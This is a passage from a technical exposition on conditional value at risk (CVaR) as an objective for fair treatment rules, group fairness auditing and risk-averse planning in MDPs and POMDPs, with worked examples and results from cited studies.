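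Pooled CVaR is open to the same objection. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, describes two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. In one prospect, Cat gets 52 and Dan gets 24 in both states. In the other, they swap outcomes in one state, which makes it a fair lottery. Pooling gives two 52s and two 24s either way, so no measure of the pooled outcomes can rank the fair lottery higher.

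Evaluating each person's prospect first doesn't necessarily distinguish a lottery from a fixed inequality. Nebel gives the worse of two outcomes a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4. By those weights, a person with an even chance of 52 or 24 has a prospect worth 31. A society in which one person has 52 and the other 24 is also worth 31. The lottery and the fixed inequality tie again because the measure applies the same weights to each person's possible outcomes as it does to inequality between people. If it instead averages each person's possible outcomes, the lottery is worth 38 to each person and ranks higher. This is why the five measures in the table correctly separate the shared-risk policy from the fixed-victim policy only when they take expectations first.

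Averaging over luck can also favor a policy whose outcomes are worse however the luck turns out. Suppose two patients need a drug and there is only one dose. Giving it to the first patient immediately leaves that patient with an outcome of 11 and the other with 1. Tossing a coin to decide takes time, which lowers each patient's outcome by one unit, so one ends up with 10 and the other with 0. At α = 0.5, the CVaR over person-level expectations is 1 without the coin and 5 with it, so it favors the toss. But 10 and 0 is a worse pair than 11 and 1 whichever patient wins, and someone who knew in advance how the coin would land would have no reason to toss it. Pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 favors the immediate dose, by 1 to 0.

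Pooled CVaR can rank an option lower even when it is better in expectation for everyone. In another of Nebel's examples, the first option gives two people 3 each for certain. The second gives 8 to one of them, chosen by a fair coin flip, and 0 to the other. Each person's expected value is 4 under the second option, but at α = 0.5 its pooled CVaR is 0, compared with 3 for the first.

Nebel proves that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for any rule for ranking distributions in which the welfare of people unaffected by a choice can alter the ranking. CVaR is such a rule, since adding people at the bottom pushes others out of the tail. No such rule can always choose the option certain to give a better distribution and also always defer to what everyone would choose for themselves, including when everyone is indifferent. Choosing between pooled and person-level tails therefore partly means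 choosing which of these two principles to give up.

### Separate people and levelling down

Rawls had a more basic objection to reasoning from risk to distribution. Someone who accepts a chance of a bad outcome in return for a chance of a good one could gain as well as lose, but a person whom society makes worse off to benefit someone else gets nothing in return. Rawls used this point against utilitarianism, but it applies to any argument that treats a population as one person facing a lottery.

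Buchak replies that her view keeps the distinction. On her view, individuals may take more risk than the cautious default in their own lives because they bear the result, but society may not depart from the default on their behalf. She uses the same difference to explain an experimental finding by Erik Nord. When judging distributions of health, his subjects gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, but most were less cautious about their own risks.

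Nord's finding is a reason not to copy α from one use to the other. A patient might accept a treatment rule judged at α = 0.5 for luck in their own treatment and still want it to protect the worst-off twentieth of patients. A developer can set the two levels separately by applying one measure to each person's outcomes and another across people.

The levelling-down objection concerns measures that give weight to equality in itself. Such a measure can improve when the better off lose and nobody gains. CVaR is monotonic, so it never rises when someone's welfare falls, but it may not fall either. If the other nine people under the fixed-victim policy also started losing 10 every day, the CVaR over person-level expectations at α = 0.1 would stay at −10. This is another reason to give the mean some weight.

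### Named groups

Developers who can't observe each person's expectation often compare groups instead, such as men and women. In *Fairness Risk Measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) call a prediction model perfectly fair if its average loss is the same in every group. Since perfect equality is rarely attainable, they train the model to minimize a risk measure of the group averages, weighting each group by its share of the population. Their main example is CVaR. Once losses are converted to rewards, taking the CVaR of group averages is the same as the person-level calculation, with groups in place of people.

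Their axioms for a suitable measure include the four coherence axioms in one form or another, plus aversity, which requires the score to be strictly worse than the mean whenever groups differ. Monotonicity also matters here because a developer who adds a large penalty for the gap between groups can end up with a model that closes the gap by doing worse for the group it served well.

Group averages can hide harm to individuals. If the ten people under the fixed-victim policy belong to two groups of five, the group averages are −2 and 0, and the CVaR over groups at α = 0.1 is −2. With one person per group, it would be −10. Dividing people into finer groups can only lower the CVaR or leave it unchanged, for the same reason that pooling does. Checking each attribute separately can also mislead. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*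 (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model is fair by each attribute separately but extremely unfair to people with particular combinations of attributes.

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and many of them will have few members in any test sample. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied how much data an auditor needs to detect unequal performance across so many groups. The usual measure is the largest gap between any group's performance and the overall average. They proved that any reliable test of this gap needs a number of independent samples at least proportional to the number of groups. They then replaced the largest gap with a CVaR of the gaps, which averages over the groups with the largest gaps. The number of samples this test needs grows at most with the square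 root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups. If the auditor can obtain two samples from any group they pick, the number needed doesn't depend on how many groups there are.

The saving comes from accepting that the test may miss a few groups. With 1,024 groups of equal weight and α = 0.05, the tail holds about 51 groups. If one group has a gap of 0.5 and the others have almost none, the CVaR of the gaps is only about 0.01. The test also measures gaps in either direction, so a group that does unusually well counts as a violation. A model that serves every group equally badly passes because there are no gaps between groups.

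### Groups without labels

Often nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, or the law forbids collecting the information, but pooled CVaR still gives some protection. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, moving all the probability onto its members multiplies their probabilities by at most 1/α, which the dual formula permits. The group's average outcome is therefore at least the pooled CVaR. This guarantee covers every group of that size or larger, including groups nobody has thought to name. Fan and colleagues interpret their measure this way when the population a policy will serve differs from the one in the study.

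At α = 0.5, for example, the pooled CVaR is −2 under both ten-person policies. Under the fixed-victim policy, any group of five that includes the victim also averages −2. Under the shared-risk policy, every group of five averages −1, so the guarantee holds but is too pessimistic. Training on the pooled tail may therefore focus on reducing bad luck that all groups share equally. The guarantee does not cover groups that make up less than a fraction α of the population.

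In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues developed a method for fairness without group labels, aimed at services that retrain on data from their users. When a model works badly for a minority, some of those users leave. The next round of data then contains fewer of them, and a model trained for the best average serves them even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues instead trained for the worst case over reweighted populations, allowing enough reweighting to cover any group above a chosen size. They limited the total amount of reweighting, whereas CVaR limits each weight separately, so their measure is related to CVaR but not identical to it.

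### Luck within groups

Recent work on aggregating risk accounts for both bad luck and unequal treatment. In *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, Almen and Dentcheva (2025) consider systems of semi-independent units, such as disaster-hit areas that share relief supplies. One approach combines the units' outcomes in each scenario and measures the risk of the total, while the other measures each unit's risk and then applies a second risk measure across units. They favor the second where fairness between units matters. It also lets units with confidential data evaluate their own risk without revealing how it arises.

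Dentcheva and Tian apply the second approach to classification, with groups of people as the units. One version of their score is (1 − κ) times the average of the groups' risks plus κ times their CVaR, where κ is between 0 and 1. The average includes every group's risk, and the CVaR adds weight to the groups at greatest risk.

If the score uses each group's mean, two groups with equal means count as equally well served, even when one faces rare disasters. Using CVaR within each group gives the group facing disasters a worse score, which is appropriate when its members can't make up for a bad outcome later. But within-group CVaR still pools the group's members, so it can't show whether the same few people always suffer the disasters.

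## Learning a treatment rule that protects the worst-off

A treatment rule assigns treatment based on recorded characteristics, such as a patient's age and diagnosis. It is the simplest kind of policy to learn because each person gets one decision and has one outcome. Most methods maximize the average outcome. Fan and colleagues instead maximize the CVaR of outcomes, an approach they call α-expected welfare maximization.

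### Why the protected group depends on the rule

Suppose a drug helps eight of every ten patients (the responders), raising their outcome from 4 to 8, and harms the other two, lowering theirs from 6 to 1.

| Rule | Mean | Worst-off fifth | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 4.4 | Two of the responders | 4 |
| Treat everybody | 6.6 | The two others | 1 |
| Treat only the responders | 7.6 | The two others | 6 |

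Who is worst off depends on the treatment rule, so a developer can't identify those people first and then design a rule for them. Without the drug, the responders are worst off. Treating everybody helps them but leaves a different group even worse off than the responders were. The developer therefore has to recompute the tail for every candidate rule.

If the records show who will respond, treating only the responders gives the best mean and the best CVaR. If they don't, the choice is between treating everybody, which has the better mean, and treating nobody, which has the better CVaR. The same conflict arises when the rule has to be simple, as in the diabetes example.

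### Estimating the tail from study data

Let Y(π) be the outcome of a randomly chosen person if everyone followed rule π. The goal is to find the rule with the highest CVaR of Y(π) within a chosen class, such as all rules that treat people whose weighted sum of characteristics exceeds a cutoff. The difficulty is that the data show each person's outcome under only one treatment. Fan and colleagues make two assumptions to get around this:

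- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment ensures this. Ordinary medical records violate it if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody wrote down.
- Overlap: everyone had a reasonable chance of receiving the treatment and a reasonable chance of not receiving it.

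Under these assumptions, the treated people with given characteristics show how everyone with those characteristics would fare if treated, and the untreated people show how they would fare if untreated. Combining the two according to the rule gives the distribution of Y(π) and its CVaR. The calculation never uses the difference between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, so it can't identify whom a rule harms.

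CVaR is the largest value that b − (1/α) × (expected shortfall below b) takes over all thresholds b, so Fan and colleagues search for the rule and b together. If any rule is allowed, the best rule for a fixed b gives each person the treatment with the smaller expected shortfall. In the drug example with b = 6, a responder has a shortfall of 2 without the drug and 0 with it. Everyone else has a shortfall of 0 without the drug and 5 with it, so the best rule for this b treats only the responders.

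There are two simple ways to estimate the expected shortfall. One keeps only the people whose actual treatment matches the rule and divides each one's shortfall by the chance of that treatment, so that they also represent the people left out. This becomes unstable when some chances are small. The other fits a model that predicts everyone's shortfall, which fails if the model is wrong. The debiased estimator combines them. For each person, it calculates

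m + (M/p) × (observed shortfall − m)

where m is the predicted shortfall under the treatment the rule assigns, p is the chance of receiving that treatment, and M is 1 if the person did receive it and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the rule would treat a person who had a two-thirds chance of treatment, b is $1,000, and the predicted shortfall is $400. If the person was treated and earned $700, the observed shortfall is $300, and the estimate is 400 + (300 − 400)/(2/3) = $250. If the person was not treated, the estimate stays at $400.

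The average of these estimates is right in large samples if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, and small errors in both largely cancel. Fan and colleagues split the data into several parts and predict each part with models fitted to the others, which keeps the model from fitting the noise it is meant to correct.

The last step is to search for the best rule. A small change in a rule's cutoff either switches some people's treatment or changes nothing, so the estimated CVaR changes in jumps and methods that follow a slope don't work. Fan and colleagues use simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the rule and sometimes accepts a worse one, but does so less often as the search continues. This helps the search escape rules that are only locally best, though a search of limited length may still miss the best rule overall.

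Fan and colleagues also bound the expected gap between the CVaR of the learned rule and that of the best rule in the class. In large samples, the bound is proportional to the square root of V/n, where n is the number of people and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Four times as much data halves the bound. The bound also grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, because a smaller tail contains fewer people to learn from. Its constants are too large for it to be a practical guarantee. In the job-training study below, the bound would be many times the amount being estimated.

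### The job-training study

The National Job Training Partnership Act Study offered training and job-search help to a random two-thirds of applicants in the United States. Fan and colleagues used data on 9,223 applicants to learn rules for deciding who should be offered training, based on years of education and previous earnings. The outcome was earnings over the following 30 months. People could decline the offer, so the results describe the effect of offering training rather than of completing it.

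Each column of this table is a linear rule learned for one target group, and each row gives average earnings in the group under that rule:

| Group assessed | Rule for worst-off 25% | Rule for worst-off 30% | Rule for worst-off 40% | Rule for worst-off 80% | Rule for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 25% | $531 | $525 | $501 | $467 | $453 |
| Worst-off 40% | $1,945 | $2,021 | $2,038 | $1,993 | $1,964 |
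| Worst-off 80% | $9,146 | $9,451 | $9,552 | $9,662 | $9,609 |
| Everyone | $15,773 | $16,093 | $16,232 | $16,404 | $16,673 |

The rule aimed at the worst-off 25% offers training to 35% of applicants, and the rule aimed at the worst-off 80% offers it to 87%. Fan and colleagues estimate that the worst-off quarter averages $530.63 under the first rule and $467.47 under the second, which is 11.9% less. Using the first rule instead of the second lowers the average earnings of the worst-off 80% by only 5.3%. The rule that maximizes mean earnings lowers the worst-off quarter's average by 14.6% compared with the first rule, while the first rule lowers the overall mean by 5.4% compared with the mean-maximizing rule.

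Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want greater equality should choose a small α, such as 0.25 or 0.3, because the percentage losses are small. But these are percentages of very different amounts. Among 100 applicants, moving from the mean-maximizing rule to the rule for the worst-off quarter raises the total earnings of the bottom 25 by about $1,950 and lowers the total for all 100 by about $90,000. An extra dollar is worth more to someone who earns almost nothing, but it would have to be worth far more to justify losing $46 for each dollar gained at the bottom. The rule for the worst-off 30% looks like a better compromise. Compared with the rule for the worst-off quarter, it lowers the bottom quarter's average earnings by $6 and raises the overall mean by $320.

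The estimates for the tail are also uncertain. If only one rule in the class is optimal, the 95% confidence interval for the worst-off quarter's $531 runs from $439 to $622. When several rules tie for best, the usual calculation is invalid because the highest of several noisy estimates doesn't follow a bell curve. Fan and colleagues' second interval, which allows for ties, runs from $146 to $915. To compute it, they simulate sampling error by multiplying each person's contribution by a random number and measure how far the maximum moves.

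Offering training to everybody gives the worst-off quarter an estimated $451, with an interval from $373 to $529. The $63 difference between the rules aimed at 25% and 80% is not much larger than the standard error of either estimate ($47 and $41). Both estimates use the same people, so some of the error cancels, but Fan and colleagues leave a formal test comparing rules to future work. The mean is much easier to estimate. With slightly more flexible rules, the narrower kind of interval extends less than 3% either side of the estimate for the mean, compared with about 18% for the worst-off quarter.

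Both kinds of interval describe the best CVaR that any rule in the class could achieve. The rule the search found may do worse, so certifying it takes a separate calculation.

Fan and colleagues tested the narrower interval on an artificial population of a million people, which they created from the study data with a generative model. At α = 0.25, the interval contained the true value in 93.1% of samples of 2,000 people and 94.9% of samples of 10,000. The estimates were too high by an average of $192 in the smaller samples and $44 in the larger ones, which is expected because the search favors rules that happened to do well in the sample. However, the artificial population matches the real one poorly at the bottom. Its best linear rule gives the worst-off quarter $1,119, about twice the estimate from the real data. At α = 0.8 the two figures are much closer, at $9,475 and $9,662, so the simulation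 is weaker evidence for small tails than for large ones.

To limit the harm to everyone else, Fan and colleagues also recommend choosing the rule with the highest mean when several tie on CVaR. A stricter option, which they have not yet developed, would allow only rules whose outcome distribution is at least as good at every rank as it would be without treatment.

### Quantiles, floors and rank weights

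Qi, Pang and Liu had already proposed choosing treatments by CVaR in *On Robustness of Individualized Decision Rules* (2019). They focus on randomized experiments with known treatment probabilities. To make it easier to search for a good rule, they replace the abrupt switch between treating and not treating with a smooth curve. Their algorithm is guaranteed to converge, though not necessarily to the best rule. Fan and colleagues extended the approach to unknown treatment probabilities and to more kinds of rule, such as decision trees, and added the confidence intervals.

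Qi and colleagues chose CVaR over an earlier proposal to maximize a low quantile (the VaR), which does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. In AIDS patients, for example, a CD4 immune cell count of 50 is much worse than one of 400, but the two count the same in a quantile objective if both lie below the chosen quantile.

They compared the objectives in a simulation where the treatment affects both the average outcome and its spread, learning rules from 50,000 people and testing them on a million:

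| Rule maximizes | Mean | 10% quantile | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.80 | −0.12 | −1.54 |
| 10% quantile | 2.72 | 0.12 | −0.94 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2.50 | 0.00 | −0.74 |

Each rule does best by its own measure. The quantile rule achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement in CVaR while lowering the mean by only about a quarter as much as the CVaR rule does. This makes it a reasonable compromise here, provided the outcomes are smoothly distributed. It could do much worse if there were a rare disaster below the quantile.

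Qi and colleagues also tested the methods on data that differed from the training data. In one simulation, the training data had 200 people and occasional extreme outcomes, which were absent from the test data. Two methods that maximize the mean chose the wrong treatment for about 40% of people, compared with 19% for CVaR at α = 0.5. But the extreme outcomes were all unusually good, and CVaR gives little weight to good outcomes, so the result does not show that CVaR would work well with misleading bad outcomes, which it weights most heavily.

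A developer who cares mainly about the average can use the tail as a constraint instead. *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Wang and Wang, 2023) maximizes the mean while keeping the tail above a preset threshold, and extends the method to treatments given in several stages. According to *Optimal Transport Learning* (2025), this method applies the threshold to a quantile, so it doesn't limit how far outcomes can fall below that quantile. In the job-training study, a developer could require the worst-off quarter to average at least $500. Of the five rules in the table, the one aimed at the worst-off 40% meets this requirement with the highest mean, $16,232, though a direct search might find a better rule.

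The equality-minded objective of Kitagawa and Tetenov weights people by rank, as the standard Gini measure does. The Gini version averages the CVaRs at all levels, with weight 2α on level α. Three-quarters of the weight therefore goes to levels above 0.5, which makes this objective much milder than CVaR at 0.25. In Fan and colleagues' artificial population, both objectives raised low earnings and reduced high ones compared with maximizing the mean, but the changes were much larger with CVaR.

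### Fair assignment and fair outcomes

None of these objectives depends on who is in the tail. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers two groups, such as men and women, and distinguishes action fairness, which concerns who gets a treatment, from outcome fairness, which concerns how people fare afterwards. In one version of the definitions, action fairness means that men and women with the same other characteristics have the same chance of treatment, and outcome fairness means that they have the same expected outcome.

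A training programme that admits men and women equally may still benefit the women less if more of them have caring duties or lack transport.

Sometimes no rule can achieve both kinds of fairness. Suppose that, among people with the same characteristics, women would do better than men by 2 units with training and worse by 1 unit without it. If everyone has a one-in-three chance of training, the expected gap is (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × (−1) = 0, so both hold. But if women do worse both with and without training, no shared chance of training can close the gap. Bian and colleagues prove that both kinds of fairness are possible only if, for every set of characteristics, neither group does better under both options.

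When exact fairness is impossible, they look for rules where neither kind of unfairness can fall without the other rising, and choose the one with the highest reward. They tested this on 18,276 Belgian car-insurance customers, where the decision is whether to class a customer as high-risk. Unfairness is the average squared difference between the sexes:

| Rule | Reward to insurer | Unfairness in assignment | Unfairness in outcomes |
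|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Fair assignment only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Equal assignment removed most of the difference in outcomes but left more than twice as much of it as the combined method did. The exact figures reflect some of the researchers' assumptions. The dataset did not include premiums, so they generated them from predicted risk and adjusted them by coverage plan and gender.

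Fairness between groups does not protect the people with the worst outcomes, since a rule that harms men and women equally meets both definitions of fairness. Conversely, a rule with a high CVaR may still give men and women with the same medical record different treatments. *Optimal Transport Learning* raises this objection to tail constraints and requires treatment decisions to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, a condition called demographic parity. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off and prevent discrimination needs to specify both requirements.

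### When a tail objective changes nothing

Maximizing CVaR sometimes gives the same rule as maximizing the mean. This happens when the class of rules is unrestricted and, for every set of characteristics, one treatment has an outcome distribution that is at least as good at every rank. That treatment has the smaller expected shortfall at every threshold, so it is the best choice at every α.

Using a tail objective can make the learned rule less accurate when the treatment changes the average outcome but not the random variation around it. Qi and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 people. A regression method aimed at the mean chose the wrong treatment for 2.9% of people, compared with 6.1% for CVaR at α = 0.5 and 7.5% at α = 0.1.

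Binary outcomes are a more common case. Bian and colleagues also studied 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, where the outcome was whether a person went on to work in the startup sector. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, the whole distribution depends on the failure rate q, which gives

CVaR = 1 − q/α if q is less than α, and 0 otherwise.

A lower failure rate never reduces CVaR, so the rule with the highest mean also has the highest CVaR. CVaR can be less informative than the mean, because at α = 0.05 a treatment that fails 10% of patients and one that fails 40% both have a CVaR of 0.

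Zhai and colleagues proved a related result in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021). A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so it is either right or wrong on each case. Among deterministic classifiers, the one with the best average accuracy therefore also has the best CVaR of accuracy, and training for the worst cases cannot improve on it.

Their remedy is to keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each prediction. Each case's chance of being classified correctly can then be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three equally common cases and three classifiers, each wrong on a different case. Each classifier alone has an average accuracy of 2/3 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 1/3, because it always fails on the same case. Picking a classifier at random keeps the average at 2/3, but every case now has a 2/3 chance of a correct answer, so the CVaR of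 those chances is also 2/3.

Zhai and colleagues use boosting to find classifiers that complement one another. Boosting trains classifiers in sequence and gives more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. On four benchmark datasets, this gave better tail performance than training a single deterministic model.

The same idea applies to treatments, but whether it helps depends on whether CVaR is computed over each person's expected outcome or over the pooled outcomes. In the drug example, suppose the records don't show who will respond and every patient gets the drug with probability 2/9. Each patient's expected outcome is then about 4.9, so the CVaR over person-level expectations at α = 0.2 rises from 4 under treating nobody to 4.9. But a few patients get the drug and end up at 1, so the CVaR of pooled outcomes falls from 4 to 3.3.

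## Planning over many steps

A treatment rule makes one decision per person, but a taxi or a robot makes many in a row, and each one affects the next. The standard way to find the best policy for such a sequence is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. It finds the best action in each state with one step to go, uses those values to find the best action with two steps to go, and so on back to the start. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps, this takes 200,000 evaluations of an action, far fewer than the number of possible policies, which has about 20,000 digits.

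Dynamic programming works for the average return because the average return from the start is an average of the average returns from each possible next state. Raising the average from a later state never lowers the average from the start, so the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Static CVaR, the CVaR of the total return measured once from the start, lacks this property.

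### A plan that reverses on the way

Suppose α = 0.75. With probability 1/2, the run ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a certain return of 10 and a gamble that returns 5 or 100 with equal probability.

| CVaR at α = 0.75 | Sure 10 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from the start | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Judged at the choice | 10 | 36.67 |

Measured from the start, the worst 75% of runs are the 50% that end in 0 and another 25%, the worse half of the runs that reach the choice. The gamble pays 5 in that half, so the sure 10 is better. An agent that applies α = 0.75 again at the choice considers the worst 75% of the outcomes still possible, which include some of the 100s, so it prefers the gamble.

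This reversal is called time inconsistency. If dynamic programming applied the same α at the choice, it would pick the gamble and produce a policy that is half as good when evaluated from the start. A robot that replans at every step with α unchanged makes the same mistake.

### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

The variational formula gives CVaR as a maximum over thresholds b. For a fixed b, the expected shortfall below it is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming can minimize it as long as the agent keeps track of how much reward it still needs to reach b. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, turned this observation into a method. They worked with costs, but for rewards the recursion is

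W_n(x, b) = min over actions of γ E[W_{n−1}(x′, (b − r)/γ)]

Here W_n(x, b) is the smallest expected shortfall from state x with n steps to go, r is the reward for the step, x′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. With no steps left, the shortfall is b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. The best CVaR from the first state x₀ over N steps is the maximum over b of b − W_N(x₀, b)/α.

With b = 10, the agent in the example reaches the choice still needing 10. The sure 10 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 2.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reversal happened because an agent that starts over at the choice also picks a new b, and the best b there for α = 0.75 is 100.

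The outer search over b gives these results:

| b | Better action at the choice | b − W/α |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tie | 1.67 |
| 10 | Sure 10 | 3.33 |
| 15 | Tie | 1.67 |
| 50 | Gamble | 1.67 |
| 100 | Gamble | 1.67 |
| 120 | Gamble | −5 |

The maximum is at b = 10, but the values are flat from 15 to 100. A local search starting at 50 would find no improvement and return the gamble. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the outer problem often has an awkward shape like this, and each value of b requires solving a whole MDP.

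The best action can depend on past rewards as well as the current state. Suppose the agent had lost 10 before the choice, with b still at 10. It would now need 20, so the sure 10 would leave a shortfall of 10, while the gamble would leave an average shortfall of 7.5. An agent far behind its threshold takes risks that it would otherwise refuse. A policy that ignores accumulated reward can't adjust its choices in this way. Bäuerle and Ott proved that an optimal policy need only depend on the current state and the remaining threshold.

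They tested the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units, plays five games with an 80% chance of winning each, and can bet any whole number of units she has. The table shows the CVaR of her final capital, estimated from 100,000 simulated runs of each policy:

| Policy optimized for | α = 0.88 | α = 0.51 | α = 0.19 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.88 (always bets everything) | 36.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
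| α = 0.51 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| α = 0.19 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| α = 0.025 (never bets) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Always betting everything turns 5 into 160 about a third of the time and otherwise loses it all. Each policy does best at its own CVaR level, and most do very badly at a much smaller one.

The idea of adding a summary of the past to the state dates back to a 1977 paper, according to the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021). Theorists still rely on this idea. For example, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) analyzes static risk measures with a state that tracks accumulated cost.

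Bäuerle and Ott's recursion has two practical weaknesses. All the feedback arrives at the end of the run, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to tell which actions helped. In runs that never end, the recursion also has a misleading solution that equals zero everywhere, and an algorithm avoids it only if it starts from a carefully chosen function. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses by rewarding each step by the amount it reduces the remaining shortfall. If the threshold b is 10 and the agent collects 4, 3 and 5 without discounting, the new rewards are 4, 3 and 3, because the last 2 units exceed the threshold. The new rewards always add up to the initial threshold minus the final shortfall, so the best policy stays the same.

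The remaining threshold can take any value, so a computer has to round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues proved that rounding pessimistically gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding optimistically gives an upper bound. If the transition probabilities are right, the policy from the pessimistic calculation has a true CVaR at least as high as the lower bound. Each bound is within γ/((1 − γ)α) grid spacings of the best CVaR. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, that is 1,980 spacings, so small tail levels and long runs may need a very fine grid.

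One run of the method solves the problem for every threshold, which gives a policy for every α. In a test on a small map, a robot lost 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell through the range of about 0.5 to 0.6, the robot switched from a short route past the craters to a longer, safer one. The method has not yet been tested on problems with too many states to store in a table.

### Nested CVaR

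Nested CVaR applies the measure again at every step, so the value of a state is

V(x) = max over actions of { r + γ CVaR_α[V(x′)] }

Dynamic programming can solve this without adding anything to the state. In the example, the choice is worth 36.67 because the agent would take the gamble, which has that value. At the start, the agent faces an even chance of 0 or 36.67, which has a CVaR of 12.22. Planning to take the sure 10 would score only 3.33, so the agent plans to gamble and does so when it reaches the choice.

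Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, formally define the consistency this achieves. If two plans give the same reward now, and the first scores at least as well as the second in every situation that could follow, a time-consistent measure must score the first at least as well now. Static CVaR fails this test because the gamble scores higher than the sure 10 at the choice, and the two plans tie if the run ends early, but the sure 10 scores higher from the start. Ruszczyński had already proved that, under a few basic conditions, every time-consistent measure must have the nested form.

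However, nested CVaR does not directly measure how bad the worst runs are. The policy with a nested CVaR of 12.22 has a static CVaR of only 1.67. If a single random draw decided both whether the run ended early and how the gamble came out, the returns would have the same distribution, but the nested CVaR would be 1.67. Nested CVaR therefore depends on when the uncertainty resolves, so a developer could change it by adding a step at which the agent learns something, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

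Over many steps, nested CVaR can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose a robot has an independent 10% chance of losing 10 at each of ten steps, and α = 0.1. The mean return is −10 and the static CVaR is about −28.5. The nested CVaR is −100, the return if the robot loses 10 at every step, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Muni and colleagues cite earlier work finding that nested policies are often overly conservative and hard to interpret. Nested CVaR was far too optimistic in the previous example, so it isn't a safe lower bound on static CVaR either.

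Entropic risk avoids the conflict because its static and nested versions are the same without discounting, but it depends on the units of the reward.

### Risk when the agent can't see its state

An agent often knows its situation only through noisy sensors. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the agent keeps a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts three planning algorithms to nested CVaR, applying it at each step to the value of the beliefs the agent might hold next. It uses the nested form because static CVaR is harder to compute.

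They tested two of the algorithms at α = 0.1 on two standard problems, a pursuit on a grid (LaserTag) and navigation where position readings are better in some places than others (LightDark). The figures are nested CVaRs of cost, so lower is better:

| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, average cost | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW, average cost | 26.04 | 37.68 |
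| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51%. However, Pariente and Indelman scored the planners by the same nested measure that the new versions optimize, so the results don't show how much the worst runs improved. They also estimated this measure by looking three steps ahead with only five sampled next beliefs at each step, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR of five samples is the worst of the five.

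Errors in nested CVaR can also build up quickly. Pariente and Indelman's bound on the estimation error contains a factor of 1/α for every remaining step, so at α = 0.1 each extra planning step can make the bound about ten times larger. Ruszczyński and Zhang found similar growth with a related measure, the expected value of the worst of N sampled next states. Their bound on the losses an agent incurs while learning is proportional to N^(H − 1), where H is the number of stages, so even with N = 2 the bound roughly doubles with each extra stage.

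In a later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR only to the agent's uncertainty about its current state. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of being on open ground, where moving forward costs 0, and a 5% chance of being at the edge of a cliff, where it costs 100, given what it has observed. The average cost of moving forward is 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100. The planner uses 100 as the cost of that step and then averages over future steps as usual.

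Existing planners need only a different cost calculation to use this approach, and the error from sampling future beliefs no longer depends on α. But the approach doesn't limit the tail of the total cost. If the robot can see exactly where it is, the CVaR of the immediate cost is just the cost itself, so the planner maximizes the average return.

For systems that run indefinitely, such as an energy store, the worst periods can matter more than the worst total cost. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimize the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has settled into a steady state. Under their assumptions, each fixed policy has the same long-run CVaR from every starting state, so an agent that reconsiders later will rank these policies in the same order. But under this measure, twenty bad days spread over a year count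 the same as twenty in a row, even if only the twenty in a row would exhaust the store. They also guarantee only a locally optimal policy, and only if learning gets close enough to it late enough in training.

### Adding a risk level to the state

Chow and colleagues' 2015 method keeps static CVaR but adds the current tail level, rather than the accumulated reward, to the state. It uses the dual formula, in which an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by w, the tail level there becomes αw.

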